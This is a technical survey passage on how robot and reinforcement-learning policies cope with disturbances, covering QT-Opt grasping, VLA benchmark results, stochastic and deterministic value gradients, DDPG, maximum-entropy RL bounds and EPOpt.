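In the main test, each of the seven arms made 102 attempts to grasp objects that were not in the training set. They succeeded in 96% of the 714 attempts, with a 95% interval of about 94% to 97%. The 2016 method succeeded 78% of the time when Kalashnikov and colleagues trained it on its original data, and 67% when they trained it on data adapted from QT-Opt's. However, this test measures how well the policies handle new objects, and nobody interfered with the grasps.

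The main text of the paper describes videos in which someone deliberately pushes an object out of the gripper and the robot goes on to grasp another. The appendix reports a quantitative test in which the researchers put a tennis ball in front of the robot and pushed the ball out of the way the first time it was between the gripper's fingers. The robot could succeed only by responding to the ball's new position. QT-Opt picked up the ball in 28 of 38 attempts (74%), against 4 of 25 (16%) for the best version of the 2016 method. The 95% intervals, 58% to 85% and 6% to 35%, do not overlap.

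The older method's result is surprising because it also chose a new motion from each image, so feedback alone was evidently not enough. One likely reason is that its attempt ended once the gripper closed, even if the ball had just moved away, while QT-Opt could open the gripper and try again. In another test, the robot had to break up a toy puzzle before it could grasp any of the pieces. QT-Opt succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts and the older method in 13 of 24, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

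The push may also be easier to handle than it looks. Both networks choose actions from the current images and have no memory of the push. Once the ball has stopped, the images show an open gripper and a ball a short distance away, as they do at the start of many ordinary grasps. Balls would have rolled away during training too, and in the later stages of data collection the arms took a random action on 20% of steps. The test shows that the policy responds to the ball's current position and can abandon a failed grasp, but it doesn't put the robot in a state as unfamiliar as those in the edited Amidar games.

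### Current robot models under perturbation

Much current research on manipulation uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Most learn by imitation, through supervised training on recorded demonstrations. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the models' brittle behaviour when conditions change to this reliance on fixed demonstrations.

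A common test for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that objects are moved by amounts too small to notice. A high score on LIBERO therefore shows something close to what Witty and colleagues call repetition.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change. Nine had learned their actions only by imitation. The tenth, RIPT-VLA, was trained first by imitation, as OpenVLA-OFT, and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows the success rates of seven models under five of the changes. The first two changes alter the state, and the other three alter only the observation.

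| Model | Standard | Robot's starting pose | Object layout | Camera | Lighting | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
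| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 73.8 |

Changing the robot's starting pose or the camera hurt performance most. π0 completed 94% of the standard tasks but under 7% when the arm began in a different pose. The camera results are harder to interpret because the researchers moved only the camera that views the whole scene. A model with a second camera on the robot's wrist still had one undisturbed view, which probably accounts for most of OpenVLA-OFT's lead over the version without a wrist camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) avoids this problem by blanking out the wrist camera in both training and testing. It also describes a test on a physical robot with the camera in a position not used in training.

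The layout scores look better than they should because they combine two changes. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well with extra objects in the scene but did much worse when the target object was in a different position. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues moved the objects for three models trained by imitation: OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with the objects moved, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

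Some of the failures resemble open-loop control. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, the arm still reached for the object's usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. In other trials, the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, and the arm made almost the same movement. The models receive new images throughout a task, as the 2016 grasping system did, but this feedback is of little use if the policy has learned to follow a memorized path.

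Scores have risen quickly since then. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus for π0.5, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% with changed starting poses, using a model trained on demonstrations that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The second figure serves the same purpose as Witty and colleagues' benchmark agents. It shows that nearly all these tasks remain possible from the new poses, so added difficulty can't explain π0's earlier failures.

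Some of the progress comes from training on the same kinds of change that the test uses. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that its model succeeded in 58.1% of tasks with a changed camera after training on standard LIBERO, and in 95.4% after training on the LIBERO-Plus training set. This result is useful to someone who knows which changes a robot will face, but it is weaker evidence about changes left out of training.

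### Reinforcement learning against imitation

There is good reason to expect robots trained by reinforcement learning to be more robust than those trained only on demonstrations, because they see the results of their own mistakes as well as the states that demonstrators visited, and can practise recovering. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) reports that several studies have found that reinforcement learning improves vision-language-action models (VLAs) outside their training conditions.

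*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares VLAs fine-tuned by imitation with VLAs fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with PPO. Under changed conditions, the PPO models were substantially better at carrying out movements and at matching instructions to objects, but no better at coping with visual changes. This makes sense if the benefit comes from practising recovery, since practice in one visual setting gives a robot no experience of another.

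The LIBERO-Plus results are less encouraging. RIPT-VLA's scores are within three points of OpenVLA-OFT's under all seven changes, including the robot's starting pose, where practice at recovery ought to help most. Reinforcement learning may have added little because OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in 97% of the standard tasks, which left few mistakes to learn from. Reinforcement learning also can't teach a robot to recover from starting poses that never come up during training.

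The direct comparison has limits too, since it covers only simulated pick-and-place tasks and its demonstrations came from a motion-planning program instead of people. People sometimes miss and correct themselves, so their demonstrations can include recoveries that a planner's efficient paths would lack. Imitation might therefore do better with human demonstrations than it did in this study.

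## Stochastic and deterministic value gradients

QT-Opt chooses each movement of a robot arm by sampling candidate actions and scoring them. Another way to handle continuous actions is to train a separate policy network that outputs the action directly, using a value gradient, the derivative of expected future reward. Early value-gradient methods could train only deterministic policies. In *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) extended them to stochastic policies, whose actions include noise. They also reported that their policies kept a simulated one-legged robot upright under much stronger disturbances than it had met in training. Whether the policy's noise contributed to this robustness depends on how noise enters the gradient.

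### Differentiating the Bellman equation

Take a deterministic policy a = μ(s), computed by a network with weights θ, and deterministic dynamics s′ = f(s, a). Let V(s) be the return from state s under this policy. The Bellman equation is then

V(s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′).

The derivative of V with respect to θ gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. Writing derivatives as subscripts, so that r_a is the rate at which the reward changes with the action, the chain rule gives

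V_θ(s) = [r_a + γV_s(s′)f_a] μ_θ + γV_θ(s′).

A small change in θ changes the action at the rate μ_θ. The new action changes the immediate reward through r_a and the next state through f_a, and the value of the next state changes at the rate V_s(s′). The last term appears because θ also determines every later action.

The formula requires V_s, the derivative of the value with respect to the state, which comes from differentiating the same equation again:

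V_s(s) = r_s + r_a μ_s + γV_s(s′)[f_s + f_a μ_s].

Both formulas give the derivatives at one step in terms of those at the next, so a program can start at the end of an episode, where nothing follows, and work backwards to the beginning. This is backpropagation, the usual way of computing derivatives in a neural network, applied to a whole episode.

Suppose an agent starts at s = 2 and should get to 0. It moves by a = −θs, so s′ = s + a, and it receives a reward of −s² at each of two steps, without discounting. With θ = 0.25, it moves to 1.5. At the last step, V_s is −2 × 1.5 = −3. One step earlier, r_a is 0, f_a is 1 and μ_θ is −2, so V_θ = (0 − 3) × (−2) = 6. Raising θ to 0.26 should therefore add about 0.06 to the return. With that θ, the agent moves to 1.48, and its second reward does rise by about 0.06, from −2.25 to about −2.19.

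### The deterministic policy gradient

The backward calculation uses f_a and f_s, so the agent must know the dynamics or learn a model of them. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed how to do without one. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), the bracket in the formula for V_θ is simply Q_a, the slope of the action-value function in the direction of the action. This gives

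V_θ(s) = Q_a μ_θ + γV_θ(s′).

Replacing V_θ(s′) by the same expression for the next state, and continuing in this way, produces a sum over all steps t of the episode:

V_θ(s₀) = Σ γ^t Q_a(s_t, a_t) μ_θ(s_t).

The deterministic policy gradient shifts the agent's action in each state towards higher values of Q, so the agent never has to search for the action with the highest value. When the dynamics are random, the gradient is an average over the states the agent may visit. The agent can learn the action-value function Q from stored transitions, much as DQN does.

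Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula has no separate term for this because Q_a already includes the action's effect on all later states.

The proof in the supplement to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* assumes that the probability of each next state varies smoothly with the action. Cai, Pan and Tang (2019), in *Deterministic Value-Policy Gradients*, note that this fails whenever the dynamics are deterministic. If s′ = s + a, for example, all the probability lies on one next state, and any change in a moves it to another, even though s + a is differentiable in a. They prove that the value gradient still exists if the policy visits only finitely many states, which it must then repeat in a loop, and if the discounted effect of a small change in state does not build up around the loop.

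Cai and colleagues checked the first condition by running a policy on a pendulum-balancing task for 10,000 episodes. They found that the policy returned to many of the same states. This is better evidence than their finding that it visited a finite set of states, which would be true of any run of finite length.

A deterministic policy gives the agent little chance to discover better actions. Silver and colleagues therefore had the agent act with added noise while it learned about the noise-free policy, much as DQN explores with random actions but learns the value of the greedy choice. The resulting policy gradient is approximate because it averages over the states that the noisy agent visits and leaves out a term for how Q changes with the policy.

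Silver and colleagues first compared the deterministic method with one that learned the mean and variance of a Gaussian policy. The test was a one-step problem in which an action consisted of 10, 25 or 50 numbers. The cost grew with the square of the distance from the best action, more steeply in some directions than in others. With 50 numbers, the deterministic method reached costs several orders of magnitude lower. They scored the stochastic policy on its mean action, so the noise in its actions did not add to its measured cost. The deterministic method still reached lower costs when both methods used the same fixed amount of noise.

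The deterministic method had only a slight lead on three standard control tasks, including a pendulum. In all ten training runs, it also learned to hit a target with a simulated octopus arm, which has 20 action variables. These experiments measure how efficiently the methods learn, and none disturbs a trained policy.

### DDPG and noise added from outside

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, combined the deterministic policy gradient with the techniques that had made DQN stable, and called the result deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DQN itself would have been impractical for continuous control because it needs a separate output for each action. For an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint, it would need 3^7 = 2,187 outputs.

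DDPG trains two networks, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that outputs the action. At each step it does the following:

1. The agent takes the action μ(s) plus noise and stores the transition.
2. It trains the critic on a batch of stored transitions, as DQN does, but with the target y = r + γQ⁻(s′, μ⁻(s′)), where Q⁻ and μ⁻ are slowly changing copies of the two networks.
3. It adjusts the actor's weights in the direction Q_a μ_θ, averaged over the batch.
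4. It moves the weights of the two copies 0.1% of the way towards the current ones.

Independent noise at every step would mostly cancel out in a body with momentum, so Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that persists. With their settings, and assuming one update per step, the noise x changes according to

x ← 0.85x + 0.2ξ,

where ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation of x settles at 0.2/√(1 − 0.85²), or about 0.38. Since the actor's outputs lie between −1 and 1, this noise is large, and it tends to push in the same direction for several steps. A deterministic policy trained in this way has therefore had its actions disturbed throughout training.

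However, the target in step 2 uses the noise-free action μ⁻(s′), so the critic learns the return the agent would get if the noise stopped after the current action. Near a ledge, it could assign a high value to a path along the edge, because a noise-free agent would never fall off. The agent learns from falling that falls are bad, but the path's value does not include the risk that future noise will cause one.

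Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on more than 20 simulated tasks with the noise switched off. They scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and a planning program with full access to the simulator gets 1. In the "hopper" task, where a one-legged robot has to avoid falling over, the five training runs averaged 0.68, with a best score of 0.94. When the policy worked from images, the average fell to 0.11, but the best score was 0.92.

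### Passing a gradient through a random action

Backpropagation cannot pass directly through a random draw, so most earlier methods for stochastic policies used a likelihood ratio. The agent samples an action, then adjusts the weights to make that action more probable if it turned out well or less probable if it turned out badly. This method requires the value of the sampled action but not the slope of Q, and its gradient estimates tend to vary a lot from sample to sample.

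Heess and colleagues used a technique called re-parameterisation, which separates the random part of an action from the part that depends on the weights. They wrote the action as

a = π(s, η),

where η is noise from a fixed distribution. For a Gaussian policy this is a = μ(s) + ση, with η drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ setting the amount of noise. Once η has been drawn, the action is an ordinary function of the state and the weights, and a program can differentiate it. Random dynamics work the same way, with s′ = f(s, a, ξ) and ξ as the environment's noise.

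The earlier formula then carries over, with an average E over both kinds of noise:

V_θ(s) = E{[r_a + γV_s(s′)f_a] π_θ + γV_θ(s′)}.

The formula for V_s changes in the same way.

The agent can estimate these averages from real transitions alone. It observes s, a and s′, then infers the noise that would have produced them. In the Gaussian case, η = (a − μ(s))/σ. If the model predicts a joint angle of 0.42 and the real angle is 0.45, the agent attributes the 0.03 difference to ξ and evaluates V_s at 0.45. A deterministic model has no principled way to account for this difference.

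The model therefore supplies only the derivatives f_s and f_a, and the states come from the environment. A model that predicts slightly wrong positions can still be useful if it predicts roughly how a change in the action would change the next state.

### SVG(∞), SVG(1) and SVG(0)

Heess and colleagues call their methods stochastic value gradients (SVG). In SVG(k), k is the number of steps the gradient passes through the learned model before a learned value function takes over.

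SVG(∞) uses no value function. After each episode, the agent trains its model and works backwards through the whole episode to compute the only policy update it makes from that episode. Because the calculation multiplies the model's derivatives at every step, their errors can compound. If each factor were 1% too large, the product after 100 steps would be 2.7 times its correct value. The researchers limited the gradient's magnitude to keep learning stable, but this cannot correct its direction.

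SVG(1) learns both a model and a state-value function V. It adjusts the weights in the direction

w[r_a + γV_s(s′)f_a] π_θ,

so each update passes through the model only once. The learned V covers everything after the next state, and its slope can be wrong too.

The factor w lets the agent reuse old transitions. It is the probability density of the stored action under the current policy divided by its density under the policy that took it. Suppose the agent took the action 0.6 when the policy's mean was 0, and the mean has since moved to 0.5, with σ = 0.5 throughout. The action is now about twice as likely, so w is about 2. The researchers capped w at 5 in most tasks to keep a few transitions from dominating. They call the version with reuse SVG(1)-ER, for experience replay.

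SVG(0) needs no model. It learns Q and adjusts the weights in the direction Q_a π_θ.

| Method | Policy | What it learns besides the policy | Where errors enter the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG(∞) | Stochastic | Model | Model derivatives, multiplied over the whole episode |
| SVG(1) | Stochastic | Model and V | One model derivative and the slope of V |
| SVG(0) | Stochastic | Q | The slope of Q |
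| Deterministic policy gradient | Deterministic | Q | The slope of Q |

SVG(0) is the stochastic counterpart of the deterministic policy gradient and reduces to it as the policy's noise shrinks to zero. While there is noise, the two methods learn different Q functions, as the researchers noted in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers. SVG(0)'s Q function gives the value of an action when the agent continues to act with noise. In the ledge example, that value would include the risk of a later slip, which the deterministic method leaves out.

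The gradient can also pass through an intermediate number of model steps. Cai and colleagues later built a deterministic family of such methods. Using more steps in these methods reduces the variance of the gradient estimates but increases the error from the model.

### When noise changes the best action

A one-step example shows what noise does to the gradient. Let Q(a) = −(a − 1)², so that the best action is 1, and let a = μ + ση. Expanding the square gives

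Q(a) = −(μ − 1)² − 2(μ − 1)ση − σ²η².

Since η averages 0 and η² averages 1, the expected value is

E[Q(a)] = −(μ − 1)² − σ².

The derivative with respect to μ is −2(μ − 1), the same as for a deterministic policy at a = μ. The noise lowers the expected value by σ² whatever the mean is, so it doesn't change which mean is best. The derivative with respect to σ is −2σ, which is negative for any positive σ. If σ is learned, gradient ascent shrinks it towards zero and the policy becomes deterministic.

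The same example shows why the slope of Q is useful. The table gives the gradient with respect to μ, at μ = 0, from two equally likely draws of noise.

| σ | η | Value gradient | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | −8.1 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 2.2 | 12.1 |

Each pair averages 2, the correct gradient. As σ shrinks, the value gradients move closer together while the likelihood-ratio estimates spread apart. Silver and colleagues note that the variance of the likelihood-ratio estimates is proportional to 1/σ². Subtracting a baseline, such as the value of the mean action, removes most of this growth. But when an action consists of 50 numbers, each sample still mixes the effects of all of them, which probably contributed to the stochastic method's poor results in the 50-number problem.

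Noise can move the best mean action when Q is not quadratic. Suppose that near its peak

Q(a) = −(a − 1)² − (a − 1)³,

so that it falls faster above 1 than below. With m = μ − 1, the expected value is −m² − m³ − σ² − 3mσ². At σ = 0.2 this is highest at m = −0.067, so the best mean is about 0.93. The noisy agent does better to aim slightly towards the gentler side, just as a person with unsteady legs walks further from a ledge.

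This shift lasts only as long as the noise does. At m = −0.067, the derivative with respect to σ is −1.6σ, which is still negative, so an agent that can learn σ will reduce the noise, and the best mean will move back to 1.

The quadratic result extends to longer tasks if the dynamics are linear and the rewards quadratic, because Q is then quadratic at every step and the policy's noise again only subtracts a constant. A legged robot is different because it falls and loses all its later rewards once it tips past a certain angle. Noise could well change the best policy for such a robot by making it worthwhile to stay further from that angle.

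Other researchers have used the quadratic case as an approximation. *Expected Policy Gradients* (2017) computes the gradient of a Gaussian policy from a quadratic fitted to Q around the mean action, since actions far from the mean usually matter little for the current update. According to *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), learning the amount of noise by following the gradient would eventually send it to zero or infinity. The paper instead sets the noise according to the curvature of Q, with little noise at a sharp peak and a lot at the bottom of a dip.

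In their experiments, Heess and colleagues kept the policy's noise fixed during training. They chose its level separately for each algorithm, along with settings such as the learning rate. Because the noise did not decrease, any shift it caused in the best mean action could last until the end of training. A NeurIPS reviewer considered the fixed noise a limitation, and the researchers replied that SVG could learn the noise, although they had not done so in the paper.

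### Learning with a poor model

Lillicrap and colleagues call DDPG "robust" because the same settings worked on more than 20 tasks. Heess and colleagues mostly use the word to mean that their methods still learn when the model or value function is poor. Neither meaning implies that a finished policy can withstand a disturbance. In Heess and colleagues' methods, the model only helps set the policy's weights during training, and the finished policy does not use it.

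Heess and colleagues tested the effect of model error in three simulated tasks. In the first, a spring joined a "hand" and a ball on a plane. The policy set the hand's velocity, while gravity and random forces also acted on the ball. The hand and ball had to reach one of two target arrangements after ten seconds, or 1,000 steps, and the agent received the reward for this only at the end.

SVG(∞) learned this task easily. An otherwise identical planner, which used the learned model to generate its own trajectories and computed gradients along those, barely improved. Its prediction errors accumulated over 1,000 steps, making the predicted trajectories very inaccurate. Because little else differed between the two methods, the comparison is a good test of the benefit of using real states.

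The value function hurt performance in this task. The researchers told the NeurIPS reviewers that the versions of SVG with a value function failed. They blamed the long episodes and the single late reward. A likelihood-ratio method also did very badly.

The second task was to steer a swimmer, a chain of three links in a fluid, towards a goal. The swimmer started in a random pose, so it had to turn first and then swim with a wave-like motion. The model had a separate sub-network for each dimension of the state. To weaken the model, the researchers reduced the hidden units in each sub-network from 20 to 10 and then to 5.

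With 20 units in the model, both SVG(∞) and SVG(1) learned to reach the goal. As the model shrank, the performance of SVG(∞) dropped sharply, while SVG(1) still worked well with 5 units. The formulas give reason to expect this, since SVG(1) passes through the model once per update and SVG(∞) does so at every step of the episode. However, SVG(1) kept a much larger value network throughout, so the test shows only that a good value function can make up for a poor model.

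In the third task, cart-pole, a cart has to balance a pole by moving back and forth. Here the researchers instead limited the value function's capacity, cutting the first layer of its network from 200 hidden units to 100 and then 50. SVG(1) lost less performance than the deterministic policy gradient. They attribute this to SVG(1)'s model, which holds information that the deterministic method has to store in Q.

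The direct comparison on cart-pole between SVG(1), which is stochastic, and the deterministic method does not isolate the effect of randomness, because SVG(1) also had a model and the deterministic method did not. Shrinking the value network in SVG(0) and in the deterministic method would come closer to isolating it, because both rely on Q alone.

The same paper also tests SVG(1) on harder tasks, in which it controls an arm that follows a moving target, a gripper that picks up a ball, a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker. Replay helped most clearly when the arm had to reach one of four targets. Some walkers had visibly worse gaits but earned similar rewards, so the reward does not fully measure how well a policy moves. These results show that the method can learn difficult tasks under the conditions it trains in.

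### A one-legged robot with noisy motors

The paper's evidence on how a trained policy responds to disturbances comes from the monoped, a one-legged robot with four controls. The robot starts each episode falling from a height and must then stay standing. Throughout training, Heess and colleagues added Gaussian noise to its joint torques, with a standard deviation of 5% of the actuators' full strength.

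Training episodes lasted 200 steps, but the finished policies kept the robot balanced for much longer. They also withstood noise of up to 25%. The researchers call this noise "adversarial", although the only noise they describe is random, not worst-case.

The 25% noise is much larger than the 5% used in training. If the noise is independent at every step and joint, a 200-step episode contains 800 draws. At the 5% level, a draw bigger than 25% of full strength is a five-standard-deviation event and would occur in about one episode in 2,200. At the 25% level, about 250 of the 800 draws would be that big. DQN's test at ε = 0.05, by contrast, used fewer random actions than its training.

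The true difference may be smaller, because the policy's own noise also disturbed the torques during training. If that noise had a standard deviation of 10% of full strength, for example, the total would have been √(5² + 10²), or about 11%. The text omits the policy's noise level for the monoped and whether that noise stayed on during the test.

Random noise drawn independently at each step is also easier to withstand than a constant push of the same size. Over 25 steps, independent pushes partly cancel, so their sum is typically only five times the size of one push, whereas a constant push adds up to 25 times. A robot whose policy tolerates 25% random noise might still fall over under a weaker force in a constant direction.

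The paper does not report success rates at any noise level, the number of trials, or how long the robot had to stay up to count as resisting the noise. It is also unclear whether 25% was the level at which the policies began to fail or the strongest noise the researchers tried. The result shows that some of these policies kept their balance under noise well above the level in their training environment, but not how reliably they did so.

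Heess and colleagues do not report testing a deterministic policy in the same way, and one could have been just as stable, so the paper does not show that stochastic policies withstand disturbance better. They mention exploration, usefulness when the agent cannot observe the full state, and the ability to learn from stored experience as advantages of stochastic policies, but not resistance to disturbance. DDPG had learned a similar balancing task while training with large disturbances to its own actions, but Lillicrap and colleagues scored it with the noise switched off.

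The noise in the monoped's policy, the noise in its motors, and the many training starts in which it was falling and had to recover could each have contributed to its stability. Researchers could test the effect of the policy noise by training SVG(0) and the deterministic method on the same robot, with equal exploration noise and 5% motor noise, and then evaluating both using only their mean actions as motor noise increases. If the SVG(0) robots stayed up more often, it would probably be because their Q function reflected the harm from future noise. Retraining both without motor noise would show how much of their stability came from training with it.

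## Whether training with disturbances makes a policy robust

The monoped kept its balance under stronger motor noise than it had trained with, but Heess and colleagues did not report how one trained without motor noise would have performed. Other researchers have trained simulated robots with and without disturbances, then compared how both performed when disturbed. Training with a disturbance usually helps against that same disturbance, but it is less clear what drawbacks it has and whether it helps against other disturbances.

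### A short route beside a drop

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal with the smallest total penalty, and each step adds a penalty of 1. A short route takes 4 steps along the edge of a drop, and a safe route takes 10 steps well away from it. Falling adds a penalty of 50 and ends the episode. At each step the agent takes a random action with probability ε. On the short route, a quarter of these random actions send it over the edge, and the rest count as normal progress.

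The agent falls with probability q = ε/4 at each step of the short route, so it falls somewhere along the route with probability F = 1 − (1 − q)^4. It takes F/q steps on average, so its expected total penalty is 50F + F/q.

| ε | Chance of a fall | Cost of short route | Cost of safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.6% | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.13 | 12.4% | 10.0 | 10 |
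| 0.2 | 18.5% | 13.0 | 10 |

The best route changes near ε = 0.13. An agent trained to minimise its cost at ε = 0.2 takes the safe route. Compared with the short route, this lowers its cost by 3 on average if the test has the same noise, and raises it by 6 if the test has no noise. An agent trained at ε = 0.05 takes the short route, so its training doesn't protect it against the stronger noise.

Training with noise therefore makes a policy more robust to noise of that kind and size, but the policy performs worse when there is no noise. The training may not help with a different disturbance. For example, if someone blocked the safe route, the agent trained at ε = 0.2 would be the one that performed poorly.

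Whether the agent learns to avoid the edge depends on the learning rule. DQN's target does not include the agent's future exploration, so DQN would value the two routes at 4 and 10 at any exploration rate and choose the short one. It would learn to avoid the edge only if the environment replaced its actions, because the falls would then be part of the dynamics.

The choice of route also depends on whether we care about the average or the worst case. If ε is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 in the test, the short route is better on average, with a cost of 8.5, but its worst-case cost is 13, compared with 10 for the safe route. Domain randomisation, a common way of training robots in simulation, varies properties such as mass and friction from episode to episode and maximises the average return. Robust reinforcement learning maximises the worst return within a set of possible environments. In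 *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) draw this distinction and then ask whether a widely used method already maximises the worst-case return.

### A reward for acting randomly

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for acting unpredictably. At each step, it adds αH to the reward, where H is the entropy of the policy's action distribution and α sets the weight of this bonus. With a finite number of actions, entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. Other researchers had noticed that policies trained this way tend to be robust, and Eysenbach and Levine tried to prove it.

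Their main theorem covers episodes of T steps in which the reward r is always positive and the next state has finite entropy. They set α to 1. The agent does not train on r itself but on a pessimistic version,

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H[s′ | s, a],

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily. The entropy term favours states where the dynamics are already unpredictable, which an adversary should find harder to exploit.

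An adversary then replaces the training dynamics p with new dynamics p̃. The size of the change at each state the agent visits is

log Σ p(s′ | s, a) / p̃(s′ | s, a),

summed over all actions and next states, or integrated if these are continuous. It is large when p̃ makes a previously common transition rare. The adversary can choose any p̃ whose total, added up over an episode and averaged over the agent's possible paths, stays within a budget B. It can spend the budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

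If J is what the agent achieves on the maximum-entropy objective with reward r̄, its return under any dynamics in this set is at least

T exp(J − B).

For a given budget, the policy with the highest J therefore has the best guarantee.

The paper prints the bound without the −B, and a one-step example shows that this is wrong. Suppose there are two actions, both earn a reward of 1, and both lead to the same state. The best policy picks each action half the time, so J is log 2, or 0.69, and the printed bound is 2. But the agent's reward plus its entropy bonus is only 1.69, even though the adversary has nothing to change. Subtracting B repairs the bound but makes it loose, so the guarantee can be far below what the agent earns. Even unchanged dynamics use up part of the budget, because every ratio is then 1 and the sum counts all the actions and next states.

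Eysenbach and Levine also show that, for discrete actions, the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode. This suggests that raising α, which makes the policy more random, should widen the range of changes it can withstand. In their example with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, the set includes extra noise and a constant shift in the next state. The largest shift it allows grows roughly with the square root of the budget.

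The paper acknowledges that the pessimistic reward requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, which is difficult unless the randomness is the same everywhere. Its set of disturbances also differs from those usually studied in robust control, and the paper does not establish whether its guarantee extends to those. An agent that trains on r in the usual way gets a guarantee for a reward other than r. The theorems cover changes to dynamics and rewards but not to observations.

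Their experiments are easier to interpret. In a simulated pushing task, they moved the puck after 20 steps. Agents trained with different values of α all did well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest α withstood larger displacements. Because the agents differed in α, this is good evidence that the entropy bonus mattered.

They also trained a robot to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the hole position where each trained policy did worst. When the hole was moved only slightly, the maximum-entropy policy and an ordinary one both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. The ordinary policy always took the same path to the hole, while the maximum-entropy policy used many. However, the maximum-entropy policy was trained with soft actor-critic and the ordinary one with TD3, and these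 algorithms differ in more than the entropy bonus.

Part of this robustness comes from variety. If an obstacle blocks one path, a policy that chooses among several still gets through on some attempts. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere is a cruder way to get variety. In a navigation task with costly areas near the start, the maximum-entropy policy acted almost deterministically beside those areas and more randomly later on. Adding Gaussian noise to an ordinary policy could also take the agent around a new obstacle, but it pushed the agent into the costly areas.

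### Switching the noise off

Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* that stochastic controllers, which choose actions partly at random, are undesirable in practice because they lack robustness, safety and traceability. They say such controllers typically don't meet the standards required for driving, industrial plants and robots. A common solution is to train a policy with noise and then deploy it without the noise.

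Removing a policy's noise usually improves its performance when nothing else disturbs the robot. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained two kinds of policy on each of six simulated robots and scored each policy with and without its noise. The noise-free score was higher in all 12 cases, by 1% to 16%.

But an agent trained with noise keeps the behaviour it learned after the noise is removed. In the two-route example, an agent trained at ε = 0.2 stays on the safe route, with a total penalty of 10, even though a noise-free agent could take the short route with a penalty of 4. Montenegro and colleagues study how much noise to use in training. Less noise brings the training objective closer to the return of the deterministic policy, but learning can become much slower or get stuck on a poor solution. They analyse noise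 added to each action and noise added to the policy's weights at the start of each episode, and show how to choose the noise level.

Their analysis assumes that the reward and the logarithm of each transition's probability change gradually with the action. This excludes sharp drops, such as when a slightly different action lowers the reward by 50. A policy's own noise is most dangerous in these cases.

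Montenegro and colleagues cite the lack of robustness as a reason for their analysis. This does not contradict Eysenbach and Levine's results, because a noisy controller can cause its own accidents and also get past an obstacle that stops a deterministic one. A policy trained with noise and deployed without it should still keep away from edges. It would probably stop varying its path, though, because a noise-free policy takes the same path every time unless something moves it.

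### Many versions of one robot

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, compared training for the average with training for the worst cases. They used two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah", and varied their physical properties. For the hopper, torso mass ranged from 3 to 9 around a mean of 6, and ground friction from 1.5 to 2.5 around a mean of 2. They also varied the damping of the foot joint and the inertia of the joints.

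EPOpt repeats three steps:

1. It samples 240 versions of the robot and runs the policy once on each, for up to 1,000 steps.
2. It keeps only the runs with the lowest returns, for example the worst 10%.
3. It updates the policy on those runs, using TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at once.

If step 2 keeps every run, EPOpt maximises the average return, as domain randomisation does. Discarding the good runs from the start of training made learning unstable, so the researchers kept every run for the first 100 updates and only the worst runs for the next 100.

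They then tested the trained hopper policies on versions of the robot covering a grid of physical properties. The policies received no information about which version they were controlling.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot with average properties | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| Varied robots, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
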